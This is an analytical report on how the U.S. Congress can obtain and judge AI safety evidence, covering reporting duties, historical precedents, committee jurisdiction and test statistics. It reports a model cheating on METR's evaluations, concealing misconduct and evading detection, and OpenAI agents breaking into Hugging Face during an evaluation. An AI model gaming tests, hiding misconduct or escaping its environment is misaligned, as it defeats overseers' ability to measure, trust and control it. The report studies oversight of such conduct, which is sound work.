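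Whether a test counts as intelligence work probably depends more on its purpose than on which agency runs it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the director of national intelligence and the NSA, among others, to work with industry on securing advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. A joint test to find out how Chinese hackers might steal a model looks much more like intelligence work than a test of whether the model can write malicious code.

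The following judgments are estimates, since no court has ruled on any of these cases.

| Activity | Does the duty to inform apply? |
|---|---|
| Collecting intelligence on foreign attempts to steal model weights | Yes |
| An intelligence agency testing a Chinese model to judge China's progress | Almost certainly |
| Joint testing by the NSA and a developer to counter foreign spies | Probably |
| The NSA benchmarking an American model under the June order | Arguable either way |
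| CAISSI testing an unreleased American model | Probably not |

The case for applying the duty to CAISSI is the weakest because CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, which the law doesn't treat as part of the intelligence community. Its informal reporting line to the White House, which PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) also describes, doesn't make its tests intelligence work. The duty would more plausibly cover the results if CAISSI ran the test for the NSA, because section 3092 covers activities carried out on an agency's behalf.

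The intelligence committees may not have been fully informed in 2026. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of the five senators who asked, among other things, what part the NSA plays in evaluating models in their August letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand. The letter is weak evidence by itself, because Warner might have already known and signed to get an answer he could discuss publicly.

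The June order provides for the government to share its assessments with AI developers "as appropriate". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that officials do not have to give Congress even an unclassified summary. A developer may therefore know how the NSA scored its model while most of Congress does not. A committee could subpoena the developer for the score, but the closest precedent for what would follow is almost fifty years old.

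### United States v. AT&T

In June 1976, a House subcommittee investigating warrantless wiretaps subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked to use the company's lines. Because AT&T had kept the letters, the subcommittee's chairman, John Moss, a California Democrat, could seek them from the company instead of the FBI.

AT&T was willing to hand over the letters, but the Ford administration feared that a leak would reveal whom the government was watching for foreign intelligence purposes. Officials nearly reached a deal with Moss in which the FBI would provide its internal memoranda on the wiretaps, with identifying details replaced by general descriptions. The talks failed, mainly over how the subcommittee could be sure the FBI had edited the memoranda honestly.

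In July the Justice Department sued AT&T, and Moss joined the case on behalf of the House. The trial judge sided with the administration, reasoning that the executive should have the final say on risks to national security.

In December 1976 the appeals court declined to rule and sent the two sides back to negotiate, using their near-agreement as a starting point. They narrowed the dispute but did not end it. In August 1977 the court rejected the House's main argument, that courts could not interfere with its subpoena at all, and the executive's, that it had absolute discretion over national security secrets. The court pointed out that the Constitution gives Congress national security powers too, such as the power to declare war. It then outlined a procedure in which subcommittee staff would compare a sample of the original memoranda with the edited ones, and a trial judge would privately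 resolve disagreements. The parties eventually settled.

The court in this case let the executive branch sue because the dispute was between two branches of government, but a company generally can't sue to block a congressional subpoena. An AI developer therefore has to risk contempt if it wants to resist a subpoena, and the Justice Department may sue it if it wants to cooperate.

The precedent fits the NSA's score for a model very well, since the developer would have the score only because the government had sent it, as AT&T had the FBI's letters. It fits poorly for records the developer made itself, such as its agent logs and the Hugging Face transcripts, because the government would first have to explain why it had any claim to them.

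The court's compromise would also work fairly well for AI test results. An agency could give a committee edited summaries, and cleared staff could check a random sample against the full transcripts. This would show whether the summaries were honest, but it would be much less useful for finding a rare event that the agency had left out, and it couldn't reveal tests that the agency never listed.

### The Senate's study of CIA detention

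*United States v. AT&T* shows how a dispute over access can end. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA detention is the most detailed example of how access works in practice when the holder of the evidence sets the terms.

In late 2007 the press revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Committee staff read the CIA's written messages about those interrogations, which described much harsher treatment than the agency had reported to Congress. In March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 to study the whole detention programme.

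The committee wanted the documents delivered to its own secure offices. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, instead offered a reading room in a building the agency leased in Virginia. The CIA would set up a computer network there and reserve part of it for the committee's staff. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, accepted. CIA contractors read every document before the staff could see it, which greatly increased the cost and delay.

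The CIA eventually delivered more than six million pages, without an index or any meaningful order, and installed a search tool at the staff's request. In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already seen were missing. The CIA had removed about 920 documents or pages in two batches. According to Feinstein, the agency first denied removing them, then blamed its contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised and promised not to do it again.

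The staff also lost the chance to question CIA officers. In August 2009 the attorney general widened a criminal investigation of the interrogations, and officers would not give interviews while they might face charges. The committee's Republicans withdrew from the study a few weeks later. The staff relied on documents and older interview transcripts, and critics of the report have complained ever since that the staff did not interview the officers it accused.

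A worse dispute followed over an internal CIA review, which the staff had found on the network. Feinstein said its findings matched some of the committee's harshest conclusions. The staff took a printed copy of part of it to the committee's safe, despite the agreement that the CIA would clear anything that left the building. In January 2014 the CIA's new director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that his agency had searched the staff's side of the network to find out how the staff had got the review. A CIA lawyer asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the staff, but the department declined to pursue either side. The CIA's inspector general found in July that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised, though a review board appointed by the agency later cleared the five of misconduct.

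The committee approved its report of more than 6,000 pages in December 2012. In April 2014 it voted 11–3 to seek declassification of a summary, and spent months arguing with the administration over redactions. It published about 500 pages on 9 December 2014, five years and nine months after the study began. Republicans took control of the Senate the next month, and the new chair, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full report, which is still classified.

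The study succeeded in one important sense, because the staff documented in detail how the CIA had misled Congress and others, though the agency still disputes part of that finding. But it required a determined chair, staff willing to spend years in a windowless office, and a party that kept its Senate majority throughout. A committee that starts similar work in 2027 is guaranteed only two years before an election could change the majority.

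Reading an AI developer's logs on its premises remains a sensible compromise, but after this case a committee should negotiate the terms beforehand. It could ask for a complete list of files on the first day, with a digital fingerprint of each, to detect any later removal or change. It could also bring its own search software, since a company that runs the search tool can see what investigators are looking for. Before an attorney general opens an investigation, the committee should also get the company's written agreement to let it interview staff, though it may already be too late to do so with OpenAI.

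### What a member can do with alarming evidence

Suppose a senator learns in a secure room that a model already on sale can do something dangerous that its developer has denied. The safest step is to ask the agency for an unclassified version of the evidence. The agency may take months or refuse, and until it agrees the senator can only hint at the danger in public. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law. He couldn't describe the interpretation because it was classified, and most people learned of it two years later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

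A senator can also share classified evidence with other senators in a closed session. Under Senate rules, one senator can force a closed session with the support of one other, while the House requires a majority vote. Harry Reid, then the Democratic minority leader, forced one in 2005 to demand progress on an inquiry into intelligence about Iraq. The majority can vote to reopen the doors, but the minority will already have made its point.

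Under section 8 of S. Res. 400, any member of the Senate Intelligence Committee can demand a vote on releasing classified information to the public, and the committee must vote within five days. If it votes to release something that the executive wants kept secret, it notifies the Senate's leaders and the president. The president then has five days to object personally in writing. If he objects, the full Senate can decide the matter in closed session. The Senate appears never to have used this process to release information over a president's objection.

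The House has a similar rule for its own intelligence committee, and the procedure is quick when the president supports release. In January 2018 the committee's Republicans voted to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and President Trump approved it within four days. When the committee later voted to release the Democrats' reply, Trump objected, and a redacted version came out nearly three weeks after the vote.

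Both rules cover only information held by the intelligence committees. If CAISI gave classified results to the Senate Commerce Committee, the committee would have no equivalent procedure to follow.

As a last resort, a member can read classified material aloud in Congress. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel convened a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and placed much of it in the record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected him and his aide for what they did at that meeting, but not for their arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers.

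The Speech or Debate Clause protects members only from courts and prosecutors. The Senate can still censure a member who discloses secrets, expel them or remove them from a committee, and agencies can become much less forthcoming. The member could also misjudge the danger, because a frightening AI transcript can mean less than it seems to, and the member could not have shown it to an outside expert first.

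### The briefings of 2026

Members of Congress often hear about AI in closed briefings. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about their newest models and the risk to critical infrastructure, according to News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). At another briefing around that time, members watched demonstrations of models with their safeguards bypassed. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he saw "very scary" and said that guardrails were needed.

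On 14 September, Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for senior officials to give all senators a classified briefing on how the administration tests frontier models before release, how it keeps advanced chips and other technology from China, and how it would defend hospitals, power grids and elections from AI-enabled attacks. The announcement named no officials and gave no date, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a staff report on FingerLakes1.com. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," Schumer said, quoted in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. As minority leader, he could not schedule the briefing himself.

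Two days later, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, was due to hold a private briefing with outside experts, including Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). Sanders did not need the administration's help, because his speakers could discuss what they knew without revealing classified information.

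A smaller classified briefing came closer to happening. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, planned one for his members in mid-November, but postponed it the week that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official scheduled to take part, came under scrutiny over Nvidia. Brugger's *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed* quotes the committee's email, which listed Anthropic's Mythos model and "federal government awareness of non-public loss-of-control events" among the topics. The email's only example was the Hugging Face incident, but the plural "events" suggests that senators wanted to know whether officials had heard of others. OpenAI has not publicly told Congress how many such events there have been.

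A classified briefing can reveal little. In September the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, gave senators a classified briefing on defence strategy that Republican Kevin Cramer called "just sort of dodge and punt", according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Jim Banks said it had answered all his questions. The committee's chair, Roger Wicker, would not say whether he was satisfied, because the session was classified. The public could not tell whether Cramer or Banks was right, and would have the same problem with a classified briefing on AI tests.

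### The argument over closed doors

Schumer has organised private sessions on AI before. In 2023, when he was majority leader, he and three colleagues announced three briefings for senators only. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*, he called one of them the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. About 70 senators attended it that July, and Schumer described it as a "candid, wake up call", according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*. He then held nine "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives, civil rights advocates, union representatives and academics talked with senators. The forums were unclassified but closed to the public and the press.

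In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call the Senate's closed sessions on AI a consequential mistake. They run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, and had objected to the sessions in a June 2023 letter to Schumer. In their account, executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could assess their claims, and the Senate released no comprehensive record. They also argue that the closed sessions contributed to the failure of the AI bills of those years, because the public never learned why the bills mattered.

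That last claim is hard to support. Senate committees also held public hearings on AI in 2023, including one with Altman, and bills often fail even after many open hearings. The complaint about the record is much stronger. An executive who misleads a committee under oath risks prosecution, and a transcript lets experts find the error. A forum that belongs to no committee and leaves no full transcript offers neither protection. If an executive had told senators at the 2023 forum that agents could never escape a test environment, nobody could now look up the statement.

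Schumer and his three colleagues in the Senate AI Working Group explained that AI does not fit neatly into any single committee's work, and that the sessions were meant to complement the committees by giving senators a better grounding in the subject. There is a reasonable case for holding some of these sessions in private. Senators may ask basic questions that they would avoid on camera, and a company's engineer may admit that a safeguard often fails if the admission will not be made public. METR's team similarly learned more from OpenAI than it could publish.

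The case for private sessions is strong when senators are learning about the technology or discussing real secrets, but weak when they are trying to establish facts. A senator loses little by learning in private how agents work, but needs an answer on the record about how many times a company lost control of its agents, and that number is very unlikely to be classified. When some of the evidence is secret, a committee can hold a public hearing first and move to a secure room for the rest, as the intelligence committees do every year when agency heads testify about threats to the country. Hickok and Rotenberg want the next majority leader to commit to a series of public hearings early in 2027.

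## Which committees oversee AI, and does the division of work help?

Neither chamber of Congress has a committee whose main subject is AI, so any of at least fifteen committees could hold the public hearings that Hickok and Rotenberg want. Most of the rules that divide subjects among committees predate today's AI systems, so a committee usually takes up AI through an agency it already oversees or through a harm in its field, such as cyberattacks. As a result, members could easily start an inquiry into an AI company in 2026, but no committee was clearly responsible for finishing one.

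### Committees, evidence and chairs

In the table, "expected" means that news outlets or law firms have named the person as the likely chair. "Next in line" means only that the person was the committee's top Democrat when the current Congress began in January 2025.

| Committee | Safety evidence within its reach | Chair from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Federal Trade Commission files, harm to consumers | Frank Pallone, next in line |
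| House Science | CAISSI's test results, other federal research | Zoe Lofgren, expected |
| House Homeland Security | CISA's records of cyberattacks | Bennie Thompson, next in line |
| House Intelligence | The NSA and other intelligence agencies | Jim Himes, expected |
| House Armed Services | Military AI tests and contracts | Adam Smith, expected |
| House Judiciary | Justice Department and FBI files | Jamie Raskin, expected |
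| House Oversight | Records of almost any agency, and of companies | Robert Garcia, expected |
| House Foreign Affairs | Export-control decisions | Gregory Meeks, expected |
| House select committee on China | Company and agency records on competition with China | Unsettled; the new House must first renew the committee |
| Senate Commerce | CAISSI's test results, Federal Trade Commission files | Maria Cantwell, expected |
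| Senate Homeland Security | CISA's records, and company records through its investigations subcommittee | Maggie Hassan, expected |
| Senate Intelligence | The NSA and other intelligence agencies | Mark Warner, next in line |
| Senate Armed Services | Military AI tests and contracts | Jack Reed, next in line |
| Senate Judiciary | Justice Department and FBI files | Sheldon Whitehouse, expected |
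| Senate Banking | Export-control decisions | Elizabeth Warren, expected |

None of these chairs was official by 4 December. According to *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), by The Rio Times' automated newsroom, House Democrats' steering committee recommends names, the party's House members vote on them, and the full House confirms the list when the new Congress opens. The House Intelligence Committee is an exception because the party leader picks its top Democrat. WSHU's *Democratic victories in House, Senate mean new leadership roles for CT lawmakers* (2026) calls Himes the front-runner for that post and reports that Blumenthal could chair the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which ran the Backpage inquiry.

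The other forecasts vary in strength. The National Law Review names Garcia, Raskin, Smith and Hassan as expected chairs but describes Lofgren as seeking her post. The Los Angeles Times' *These California lawmakers are positioned to reshape Washington's climate agenda* (2026) calls her the likely choice. The forecasts for Reed and Warner rest on little more than an almost two-year-old list of senior Democrats in La Opinión's *Líder Schumer revela a los senadores demócratas de mayor rango* (2025).

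Oversight of a single department can be split between committees. The Commerce Department runs both CAISSI and the export controls it used in June to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees CAISSI's testing and the Banking Committee oversees the export controls. In the House, the Science Committee oversees the testing and the Foreign Affairs Committee oversees the controls. A senator who wanted to know whether CAISSI's tests justified the order against Anthropic would need the Commerce Committee to ask for the tests and the Banking Committee to ask for the reasons behind the order.

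It isn't clear who will take the lead in 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the main committees on AI and data centres to be House Energy and Commerce and the Senate's Commerce, Banking and Energy committees. The National Law Review instead points to Lofgren, who has promised to focus on "responsible regulations for AI", and Hassan, who has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety. Garcia may have the most practical power, since his committee has the widest reach. In the current Congress, its chair only has to consult the ranking member before issuing a subpoena, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*.

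### A disaster subcommittee investigates OpenAI

The most formal congressional investigation of OpenAI in 2026 came from a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Hawley used that subcommittee because he chaired it, just as he had used a Judiciary subcommittee for his chatbot inquiry in 2025.

A chair who cares about a subject can find a way to investigate it, and Hawley accomplished more than the committees with clearer jurisdiction over AI. But if he had subpoenaed OpenAI, its lawyers could have questioned whether a disaster subcommittee had authority over cybersecurity tests. A similar argument succeeded in *Rumely*. It would probably have failed here, because the parent committee covers homeland security and much of the government's work, but it could have delayed him.

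The leaders of a House Homeland Security subcommittee, the Senate Commerce Committee and Blumenthal separately asked about the same incident, although Blumenthal is the ranking member of a subcommittee of the same Senate committee as Hawley's. Their questions overlapped, but there is no public sign that they and Hawley shared what they learned with each other.

Dividing the work among several committees was probably not the main reason they learned so little, since a single committee that sent only letters might have done no better. But when several committees pursue the same subject, each has less reason to spend months enforcing a subpoena, because another might do it.

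### Who got to question Nvidia

More seriously, the Nvidia interviews of December 2026 show that the members with the most relevant knowledge may not get to question a witness. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, Intelligence Committee and select committee on China had arranged to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 1 December. The day before, the Intelligence Committee's Republican chair, Rick Crawford, withdrew his committee. That left only four members to question Huang, the chair and ranking member of each of the other two committees, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang to avoid intelligence committee scrutiny in hearing*. The New Republic's *Republicans Block Key Intelligence Leaders From Jensen Huang Hearing* reported that the Intelligence Committee also lost its chance to question the company's general counsel, Tim Teter.

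According to The Daily Beast's *Republicans Accused of Plot to Bury Sex-Mad CEO Spy Scandal*, Crawford's spokesperson called the split between committees a sensible division of labour. Foreign Affairs would lead the unclassified interviews with help from the China committee, and Intelligence would read the transcript and pursue anything that required a classified setting. Crawford also said he would worry about members hinting at classified information in an unclassified interview. Himes, the top Democrat on Intelligence, replied that the committee's regular intelligence briefings made its members best placed to ask how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Jeffries accused Republicans of trying to bury the scandal.

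Crawford had a point, since a well-informed question can reveal what the questioner knows. But the committee could have cleared some questions beforehand and given them to the four members who attended. Crawford had also signed the letter demanding that Huang appear, so his late withdrawal was bound to look suspicious.

An AI inquiry could easily run into the same difficulty. Suppose the NSA told the Intelligence Committee that a model had failed a test, and the developer then assured the Commerce Committee that the model was safe. The Intelligence Committee members, who could recognise that assurance as false, would not hear it.

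Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in the House interview, according to the committees' count in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). At the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing two days later, he acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, which he had been less definite about in private.

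This is weak evidence that a second committee can get a better answer than the first, because television cameras or two more days of preparation could also explain the change. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026) noted that much of what Huang told the senators repeated what House members had already described to the press. The House committees published the transcript only the day after the Senate hearing. If senators had been able to read it first, they could have asked him directly about the differences.

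### Research on overlapping committees

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether overlapping committees strengthen Congress or weaken it. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) tested the question in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* with a survey of federal executives in 2007 and 2008. They contacted 6,690 people who ran government programmes and got at least partial answers from 2,225, in 128 agencies and bureaus.

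The executives rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over their agency's policy. They also estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency, choosing from bands such as "1–2" or "3–4". Clinton and colleagues subtracted each executive's rating for committees from their rating for the White House, which gave a score from −4 (complete domination by Congress) to +4 (complete domination by the White House).

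The White House tended to have more influence where more committees were involved. Across agencies, having three or four committees rather than one or two was associated with an influence score 0.22 higher, nearly a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary). Among executives in the same agency, the difference was 0.07 to 0.09, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The pattern held after accounting for the number of policy areas an agency covered, its political leaning, and whether its work was a priority for President Bush.

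The study's setting closely matches 2027, because a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president in his second term at the time of the study. But it covers only that Congress and relies on officials' impressions, and two-thirds of the people contacted did not reply. The larger estimate is only about twice its margin of statistical error, so the true effect across agencies could be much smaller.

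A more important limit for AI is that the researchers measured influence over policy, not access to evidence. An agency might ignore what six committees want it to do and still send documents to all six. The researchers also did not study private companies, which hold most AI safety evidence. Their results give Congress good reason to worry about its influence over CAISI but little evidence about whether OpenAI would hand over its logs.

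Clinton and colleagues considered two explanations. Committees may disagree with one another, or they may agree but find it too hard to coordinate. The researchers could not clearly separate the two, though the number of committees seemed to matter more than how far apart they were politically. Coordination is difficult. At one point, 108 committees and subcommittees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security. When Congress studied its own organisation in 1993, it telephoned agencies as one way to find out which committees oversaw them.

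In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that Congress had weakened its own oversight of intelligence, even though it had specialised committees for the job. For many years both chambers limited how long members could serve on these committees, so members often left as they were becoming knowledgeable. Other committees controlled most of the intelligence agencies' funding. Members also had little to gain with voters from secret work on a subject that few constituents followed. If she is right, giving oversight of AI to a single committee would achieve little unless its members could stay for years and had some control over the agencies' budgets.

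### The case for rivals

Other scholars think overlap helps. Clinton and colleagues summarise one version of the argument, in which several committees are more likely than one to detect wrongdoing, provided they work independently and don't undermine one another.

A simple calculation shows why the condition matters. Suppose a committee has a 30% chance of discovering that a company has left out an incident. If three committees search independently, each with that chance, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will find it. But if each committee searches less hard because it expects the others to find any omission, and its chance drops to 10%, the three together have only a 27% chance, slightly worse than the 30% chance of one committee that knows it is responsible.

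The 2026 inquiries were not very independent, because most members who asked about the Hugging Face incident drew their questions from the same few documents, chiefly OpenAI's report and METR's review. These members would probably all have missed anything that both documents omitted. Rival committees would be more useful if they sought different records, for example if one obtained OpenAI's staff messages and another Hugging Face's network logs.

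The law review article *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that Congress is not well designed for oversight, but that its oversight still significantly affects how agencies behave. The same seems true of AI oversight. Hawley's hearing put METR's findings on the record under oath, even though an unlikely subcommittee held it.

### One committee for atomic energy

The main alternative is to give the whole subject to one expert committee, as Congress did with nuclear technology from 1946 to 1977. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber and sole responsibility for bills on the subject. It oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme.

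The committee's greatest advantage was its legal right to information. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", as intelligence agencies must now do for the intelligence committees, so the committee did not have to know what to ask for. A 1954 law put the same duty on the Defense Department and required other agencies to supply information about their atomic work on request. The committee also had some power to block decisions before they took effect. Congress could not simply copy that power today, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes are unconstitutional.

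Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had time to become experts. Representative Chet Holifield served on it for 28 years, and Representative Melvin Price from 1946 into the 1970s. Its staff could also be formidable, especially under William Borden, executive director from 1949 to 1953.

Critics accused the committee, with good reason, of becoming an advocate for the technology it oversaw. Under both parties, it pressed for more nuclear material and more weapons. Some of its leading members, such as Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, the home of Los Alamos, came from states with large nuclear sites. Because other committees had no jurisdiction over nuclear matters, doubters elsewhere in Congress had few official ways to challenge the committee.

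The committee could still be tough about safety information. In 1956 the commission's own advisers doubted that a company could safely operate an experimental reactor planned near Detroit. The commission approved construction anyway, and would let the committee have the advisers' report only if the committee kept it confidential. The committee's leaders objected, and in 1957 Congress required the commission to publish such reports. The requirement was part of the Price-Anderson Act, which also limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, so Price and Anderson helped both to protect the industry and to expose its safety problems.

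Congress eventually lost confidence in the arrangement. It split up the commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and a new regulator took over in 1975. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977 and divided its subjects among other committees.

A joint committee would suit AI less well than it suited atomic energy. In the early years of atomic energy, the government owned the nuclear material and the main facilities, so requiring agencies to inform the committee covered most of the important evidence. A similar requirement for CAISI and the NSA would give a joint AI committee their test results but not OpenAI's incident log. The committee would also need safeguards against becoming an advocate for the industry, because members from places with many AI companies would probably want seats. Such members often know the industry well, but some of their voters depend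 on it.

Attempts to copy the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for intelligence oversight have failed. Senator Mike Mansfield cited it when he called for a joint committee on intelligence, according to a CIA note, *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. The 9/11 Commission suggested the same in 2004. Congress changed other parts of its intelligence oversight that autumn but did not create a joint committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004). Existing committees would have had to give up power to a new one, and the fifteen committees with a stake in AI would probably be just as reluctant to do so.

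### A select committee or a caucus

A select committee would be easier to create. The House can set one up by majority vote, give it subpoena power and choose its members from several existing committees. But it usually can't advance bills, and it expires with each Congress unless the House renews it. House Democrats are considering new select committees for 2027, but the themes the National Law Review reports are affordability, accountability and anticorruption.

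A broad select committee on AI might become the sixteenth committee with an interest in the subject. The China committee, for example, didn't prevent the dispute over the Nvidia interviews and was one of the three committees involved. A select committee would be better suited to a narrower task, such as establishing how often AI developers have lost control of their agents. It should include members of the Intelligence Committee, so that at least some of the members questioning a company would also know what the intelligence agencies had found.

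The House already has a less powerful group devoted to the subject, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which members join voluntarily. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 members launched it on 19 November, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members after security incidents, and to help members who don't sit on the relevant committees.

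The caucus can act quickly because it doesn't have to settle which committee has jurisdiction. But it has no subpoena power, so companies can decline its invitations or choose what to tell it. Misleading the caucus probably wouldn't break the law against false statements in committee investigations. It may be most useful for finding the right questions and passing them to a committee chair who can demand answers.

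House Democrats could also reduce the duplication without creating anything new. Morrison Foerster reports that Raskin has been meeting party leaders to divide the oversight work among committees. After the House adopts its rules in January, each standing committee must send the Oversight Committee its investigation plan. If those plans put one committee in charge of the OpenAI incidents and had it share its documents, the others could check its work without sending OpenAI the same questions.

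## Can Congress judge technical evidence for itself?

A committee that gets full answers from OpenAI must still work out whether they show that the company's models are safe. Congress is fairly good at finding out what a company knew and whom it told, which mostly takes documents and persistence, but it is less good at judging test results. House committees have far fewer staff than they had in the 1970s, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Congress can still commission tests, and in 2026 GAO investigators tested four AI products without telling the companies.

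### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. METR's usual measure is the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

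The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
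| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they leave those four tasks out, and 70% if they count cheating as success.

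Each method has some merit. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success probably overstates the model's coding ability, though skill at finding loopholes is itself a security concern. Leaving the attempts out avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

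METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A senator who quoted 11.3 hours as reassurance, or 270 as a warning, would be citing a number that METR did not rely on for its conclusion.

METR also found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including attempts to conceal misconduct, and METR reasoned that a company able to catch these would probably catch worse. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Within three weeks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which noticed before OpenAI did. This does not directly refute METR, because the monitoring it had praised covered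 OpenAI's internal use of its models, and the attack came from an evaluation. But it does suggest asking exactly what a company's monitoring covers.

### What a clean test can prove

Companies will often tell a committee that a model passed a test with no failures. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times the test was run.

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

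| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits, or even zero. But a company that reports 100 clean runs has not shown that failures are rarer than about one in 33, and a popular chatbot may handle a million conversations in a few hours.

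The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Running ten questions a hundred times each gives a thousand runs, but these may reveal little more than ten separate tests would. The roughly 10,000 agents in OpenAI's July evaluation also don't count as separate trials, because many of them exchanged messages.

It assumes, too, that the testers would notice a failure. If they catch only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

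Finally, an attacker can deliberately keep trying to get a forbidden answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 95% chance of getting at least one in 300 attempts. A low average failure rate may therefore be good protection against accidents but not against a persistent attacker.

A committee doesn't need to run a test to find out whether the result deserves much weight. It could ask the people who did:

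- What counted as a failure, and how would the result change under another reasonable rule?
- How many runs were independent, and what failure rate does the result leave possible?
- How many failures would the reviewers have missed? (They can plant some known ones in the records and see how many they find.)
- Did the test use the version that customers use, with the same safeguards?
- What could a person have done without the model?
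- Did the model show signs of knowing that this was a test?
- Who paid for the work, and who could edit or block the report?

METR was unusually frank in its June post about OpenAI's control over the text. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidential information, and that it had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

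### Who helps members

Committee staff do most of the work of preparing these questions. House committees had more than 2,000 staff in 1978 and 1,170 in 2023, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited by Saksa in Roll Call. Total House staff rose from 8,831 to 9,247 over roughly the same period. According to Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, staff who work for members have shifted from committees to members' personal offices, where they spend much of their time on constituents and the press.

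These counts are approximate. Brookings (2016), which publishes long-running statistics on Congress, warned of errors in its own estimates and noted that the Research Service counts names in telephone directories by hand. The decline is too large to be explained by counting errors. In 2023 the House had fewer than 60 staff per committee, including those who handle schedules and press releases, to serve both parties and cover every subject.

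The Congressional Research Service has roughly 600 employees. It can explain a technical dispute or the relevant law, often in a confidential memo to one congressional office, but it doesn't audit companies or test products.

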